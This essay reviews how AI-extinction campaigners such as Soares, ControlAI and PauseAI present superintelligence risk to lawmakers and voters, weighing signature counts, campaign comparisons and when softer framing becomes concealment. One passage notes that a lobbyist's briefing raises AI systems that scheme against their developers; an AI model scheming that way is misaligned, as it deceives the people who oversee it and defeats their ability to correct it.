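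Soares also discusses SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. A friend who had helped write it thought it had been slightly too controversial, but Soares thought it had been too timid, because politicians such as Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance talked about regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry. He thought that requiring only annual reports made the danger hard to believe in.

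Soares accepts that he and his friend each read the case as support for what they already thought. The remarks by Cruz and Vance are also weak evidence about why the bill failed, since neither had a vote on it. The friend later said the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their sense of what people in Washington would accept, but pointed out that the boldness that worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

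One reader of the post agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but thought it a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the audience doesn't find it obvious. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid, and feel less free to ask why anyone would believe the claim. Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to pretend. His argument is also more about manner and content than order, so a speaker could describe Go first and superintelligence last without embarrassment at either point.

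### Four reasons not to avoid extinction

The book's website answers the advice to talk about job losses, bioterrorism or data centres' water use instead. Writing for himself and Yudkowsky, Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons for rejecting it:

- **Honesty:** Arguments about problems the speaker considers secondary tend to sound slightly wrong, so listeners conclude that the speaker is confused or hiding something.
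- **Necessity:** In the authors' experience, frank conversations about superintelligence go better than attempts to redirect people to other issues.
- **Relevance:** Measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism would not stop companies from building superintelligence.
- **Time:** There may not be enough years left to lead people gradually from familiar issues to superintelligence.

The point about relevance does not depend on evidence about audiences, because a legislature can pass a law against fake videos without any member having thought about superintelligence. The authors accept that some measures would help with both kinds of problem, as Trippenbach and colleagues hope.

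The claim about necessity depends on Soares's own meetings, and people who agree to dine with him may be unusually open to the subject. The argument about time depends on a forecast that many listeners reject. It also applies only to easing people in over years, not to spending five minutes on a familiar example before raising superintelligence. The authors call themselves nerds and claim no expertise in politics.

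### How ControlAI briefs a lawmaker

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, tried the open approach on a much larger scale. Alfour, who originated its plan, recalls in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that many policy experts told the group it could not talk to politicians about extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation. Some recommended talking about "current issues" instead. By February 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers, and 112 had backed its campaign.

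Leticia García Martínez, who led most of these meetings, describes her approach to a 45-minute briefing in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). She advises against starting with "AI poses an extinction risk", because the lawmaker will ask how, and an unknown adviser lacks the authority to answer convincingly. She starts instead with the 2023 extinction statement and says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads signed it.

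She then hands over the list of names and briefly explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are. Some lawmakers are surprised to find the heads of AI companies on the list. García Martínez says she was surprised too, and wondered why these executives were concerned. She uses this question to introduce an explanation of how companies develop AI.

She explains that engineers write ordinary software line by line, whereas an AI system learns from data in ways that even its developers don't fully understand. She recommends introducing harder ideas, such as AI systems that scheme against their developers, only after this explanation. She replaces jargon such as "AGI" with plain descriptions, brings newspaper articles, and compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which companies must show to be safe. At the end, she asks the lawmaker to support the campaign.

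ControlAI mentions extinction almost at once but attributes the warning to others, and it raises uncontrolled superintelligence only after some preparation. This differs from both the bold opening and the gradual one. Engagious recommends almost the reverse, with current problems first and catastrophe third. *AI Safety Briefing*, a sheet written for Congress, is closer to the bold version of the Go message because it opens with the word "Superintelligence" and immediately defines it.

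Some lawmakers object that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investors. García Martínez answers that independent scientists have given the same warning, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak publicly. Others find the technology unimpressive, including one staffer who told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!"

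In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2026) recalls a later meeting in which a parliamentarian stopped her halfway to ask what they could do about the problem. She now mentions practical steps earlier. She also warns that confidence carries little weight in Parliament, where everyone is trying to influence somebody, and recommends that speakers say how certain they are and admit the limits of their expertise. Soares's advice to sound unashamed is compatible with hers, but a speaker who merely sounds sure is following neither recommendation.

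### What the signatures show

When ControlAI first showed its statement to MPs and their staff, they said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". They were wrong. The signatures are good evidence against the strong claim that politicians can't tolerate the subject, but much weaker evidence that the lawmakers who signed came to believe superintelligence could end humanity.

The statement has three short paragraphs. The first reports that experts and company heads consider the risk of extinction a global priority. The second praises specialised AI for helping science, medicine and public services, and adds that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The third asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. A lawmaker who privately doubts that extinction is likely could still sign because she wants the government to keep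 its promise, since the sentence about extinction only reports what other people have said.

A reader of Alfour's post counted 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the signatories, and searched for what five of them had said about AI. One had given a speech about the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the reader found either nothing or remarks about deepfakes, sexualised images and data centres. According to the exchange in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, 33 MPs had recently signed a motion about chatbots that endanger children. The reader took this as a sign that a few dozen MPs will sign most critical statements about AI. The child-safety message also did not attract noticeably more MPs than the one that mentions extinction, although the two campaigns differed too much for a proper comparison.

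Alfour reported 150 people briefed and 112 supporters, but some supporters signed without a meeting, so fewer than three-quarters of those briefed signed. García Martínez reported that about one in three of the lawmakers she met had signed by May 2025. By early 2026 the rate was about one in two, according to ControlAI (2026).

The most detailed assessment appeared on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism. lgonza (2026) and a co-author counted 125 supporters by 5 May, 93 of them in Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The assessment is not independent, because both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI could comment on the draft. They disclose this conflict of interest.

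A comparison with eight other British campaigns found that ControlAI had recruited supporters unusually fast, at about 94 a year, with only about three people working on it in Parliament. That figure includes MPs, members of the House of Lords and members of the devolved legislatures. The Westminster supporters were split almost evenly between the two Houses, so about 46 of the 94 were MPs. The campaign looks less exceptional when only MPs are counted, as the last column shows.

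| Campaign | What MPs supported | MPs | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Statement on AI risk and regulation | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | About 5.5 years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | About 12 months | About 87 |
| The Big Ask | A motion for a binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 |

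ControlAI was at a disadvantage because it started without contacts in Parliament and few members knew its subject, whereas climate change and Europe were already familiar. But none of these campaigns tried a different opening on the same issue, so the comparison can show that ControlAI's meetings were productive for their cost, but not that talking about extinction was the reason.

The parliamentarians who accepted a meeting may also have been more curious or worried about AI than their colleagues. According to the assessment, the 125 supporters make up about 9% of all UK parliamentarians, which implies a total of about 1,400. ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings, so even if each was with a different person, it had met only about one in nine.

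Recruitment also became easier as the list grew. García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to win, but that after 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues, and MPs felt safer joining people they trusted. The early signatures are therefore better evidence of how well the message worked, since later signers might have joined because a friend had.

Some supporters did more than sign. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk in January 2026, though one sceptical reader of Alfour's post noted that the Lords has little power and debates several subjects every working day. In March, a ControlAI supporter, Alex Sobel, drafted an amendment with the group's help that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by early May. Drafting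 an amendment takes more effort than signing a statement, so it is better evidence that at least a few lawmakers took the warning seriously.

ControlAI could test its opening by randomly assigning half its meetings with lawmakers to start with the extinction statement and half with deepfakes. The invitations would mention only a briefing on AI. After the opening, every lawmaker would hear the same explanation of superintelligence and receive the same request. Six months later, someone unconnected with the campaign could ask the lawmakers what they had signed and why.

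### Politicians were already changing their minds

Lawmakers elsewhere also became more willing to discuss the subject. At a US House committee hearing in June 2025, members talked about AGI and its risks in a way that would have been unthinkable months earlier, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Min, describes a congressional roundtable in April 2026 where the conversation moved from chatbots and government data to fears of "destruction". In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026).

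ControlAI cannot take credit for all of this change, though the comparison isn't clean, because the group had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices by spring 2026. García Martínez herself attributes part of the change in Britain to deepfakes, which had made AI's harms harder to ignore, and to rapid progress, which had made the subject feel immediate. Someone who refused to discuss extinction in 2023 might have listened in 2026 however the conversation opened.

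### Starting from the listener's own worries

The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, but its guide for ordinary speakers, *How to discuss AI Risks*, recommends a gentler approach. It suggests starting with shared values, such as wanting cars not to explode and medicines not to have unexpected side effects. It also advises speakers to listen first and use the other person's worries to introduce AI risk. For example, fear of unemployment may be partly a fear of losing control over one's life, which is close to the fear that humanity could lose control to AI.

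The guide suggests a different way to introduce the subject, but it still makes the main point in plain language. It recommends saying "human extinction" instead of "existential risk", and summarises the problem in two sentences, saying that many experts expect AI will soon be far smarter and more powerful than people, and that there is a good chance nobody will be able to control it.

Volunteers tried a similar approach with voters in New York in spring 2026, while campaigning for Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who favoured AI safety. One volunteer, with about 160 hours of canvassing experience since 2020, reports in *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* that about 90% of the voters they talked to had a full conversation about AI. The voters accepted phrases such as "we could lose control over it" and the claim that companies don't know how their own systems work.

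The volunteer did not ask voters to agree that extinction was a bigger worry than unemployment, and thought talk of everyone dying soon would discourage them. The figure covers only conversations with people who stopped to read a flyer. The volunteer judged which conversations were persuasive, and nobody checked how these voters later voted or what they believed.

Some voters who agreed with the campaigners may also have misunderstood them. One reader suggested that when ordinary people say they fear losing control of AI, they mean that companies, governments and employers control it instead of them. A voter could therefore agree that losing control is a danger without imagining a machine that nobody controls. The volunteer was content with this, comparing it to astronomers and UFO enthusiasts who both want better telescopes. That works for electing a candidate, but a speaker who wants to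 explain superhuman AI would have to ask what the voter meant.

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, assumes that people will instinctively dismiss its warning as "crazy talk". Its *Communication Strategy* therefore recommends deferring to experts, using simple language and stressing uncertainty, instead of predicting that AI will take over. García Martínez begins a briefing in a similar way. PauseAI also forbids "tactical self-censorship", arguing that if every group hides how worried it is, nobody will be left to tell the truth.

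### Most politicians may never have heard the argument

Alfour thinks most politicians have heard neither opening message, although arguments about which to use assume that the audience is hearing one of them. In his experience, persuading politicians is the easiest step. It is harder to get their attention, inform them and find something they can do. García Martínez's meetings support part of this. She estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, often from occasional use of a chatbot.

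The number of meetings could matter more than the wording. Suppose a campaigner briefs 100 lawmakers and 40 sign. A better opening that persuaded 50 would add 10 signatures, while briefing another 100 lawmakers with the old opening would add 40 if they signed at the same rate. The advantage of more meetings shrinks as the campaigner runs out of willing lawmakers, and wording can also affect how many accept an invitation or recommend the briefing to a colleague.

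The record so far suggests that more meetings are possible. ControlAI's two staff members in Canada and Germany, one in each country, raised the number of lawmakers they had briefed from about 50 to more than 100 in two months in early 2026. But lawmakers who hear a warning may not act on it. A reader of Alfour's post pointed out that many important people seemed to have read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* without much changing, and argued that it takes less persuasion to win support for a vague statement than for a law that would cost companies a lot of money. Among voters, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a similar gap, with 27% thinking extinction from AI likely but only 6% ranking AI among their top two issues.

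### Critics who would object to any order

Some people, such as Matt O'Shaughnessy, reject warnings about superintelligence because they think the warnings are wrong. O'Shaughnessy would find a speech more agreeable if it started with the nearer problems that concern him, but he would probably object as much as before if the speaker then used those problems to argue for a ban on superintelligence.

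*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects that the argument for AI doom is unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could show it to be wrong. It also complains that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text for critics to answer. The three writers have a stake in the dispute, since they published the essay on the website of Mechanize, an AI company, and say critics have accused them of work that will destroy the world. One reader replied that it was unreasonable to accept only empirical evidence. If the essay is right, speakers need to say what result would change their own minds, whatever opening they use.

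Others distrust the people who give the warnings. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently, most academics regarded research on existential risk from AI as very fringe. Naomi Saphra, who studies how AI models work, compared the suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Soares's kind of conviction could make such listeners more suspicious.

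The proposed remedy can put people off too. One reader of Alfour's post found the arguments for catastrophe quite solid, but already distrusted governments and feared that stopping AI would require control over hardware, software and perhaps private life. This reader needed to know how a ban could work without the surveillance they feared, which a gentler introduction would not have explained.

Raising alarm may also do harm that counts of supporters don't measure. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses a violent attack linked to a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public discussion server. The article suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of the way a community focused on existential risk had raised the alarm. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally. One case can't establish that this messaging caused the attack, but it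 is a reason for speakers to say what peaceful action they want as well as what they fear.

### When does a lesser concern become concealment?

A speaker can begin with a familiar subject without hiding anything. In testimony to a US House committee, Beall (2025) began with headlines about America's AI race with China, then said there were really two races, a familiar one for economic, military and geopolitical advantage and another towards artificial superintelligence. The committee learned his main concern within a few sentences, before he could use the first race to justify a request.

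Suppose a campaigner who cares little about deepfakes asks a senator to sponsor a law against them, hoping it will slow AI development in general. The campaigner doesn't mention this hope, and the senator agrees because fake images have hurt her constituents. Even if everything the campaigner said about deepfakes is true, this is concealment. The senator took a political risk without knowing the campaigner's purpose, and she might have decided differently had she known.

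Between these cases, much depends on what the speaker believes and what the listener expects to hear. A children's charity can ask for age limits on chatbots without giving its opinion on superintelligence. A group that exists to prevent extinction has more to explain when it asks for the same law. Trippenbach and colleagues say openly in their paper that they also want to prevent catastrophes, but a parent who signs a petition about chatbots is unlikely to have read it. One sentence in the petition about the group's wider aim would remove most of the problem.

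Alfour is stricter, saying that many people would consider it dishonest to work for an AI policy organisation, believe in the risk of extinction and not make that abundantly clear. But time is limited in a first meeting, and leaving something out is not always an attempt to mislead. A speaker can settle many doubtful cases by answering truthfully when someone asks what worries them most, and by raising that worry unprompted before asking for a commitment.

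A campaign about a lesser concern can look suspicious once the group behind it speaks openly about extinction. Before its work on superintelligence, ControlAI ran a campaign against deepfakes, one of several short campaigns that Alfour says helped the group get started financially. Under his 2026 post, a reader who took the danger of extinction seriously guessed that the group had run the deepfakes campaign in bad faith, to slow AI down, and called it misleading. Alfour denied misleading anyone and pointed to fraud and to sexual images made without consent. The exchange doesn't establish the group's motives.

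García Martínez expects inconsistency to do serious damage in Parliament. If an adviser changes the message to please one party, she warns, people will notice and stop trusting the adviser. Lawmakers compare what advisers tell them, and one who feels used may also distrust the next group that comes to talk about AI.

Nobody appears to have measured how much trust speakers lose when listeners discover that they hid a concern. Campaigners may underestimate this loss because it is harder to see than the harm from being blunt. A lawmaker who dislikes the word "extinction" can decline a meeting the same week, while one who feels deceived may stop answering emails a year later, and the campaigner may never learn why.
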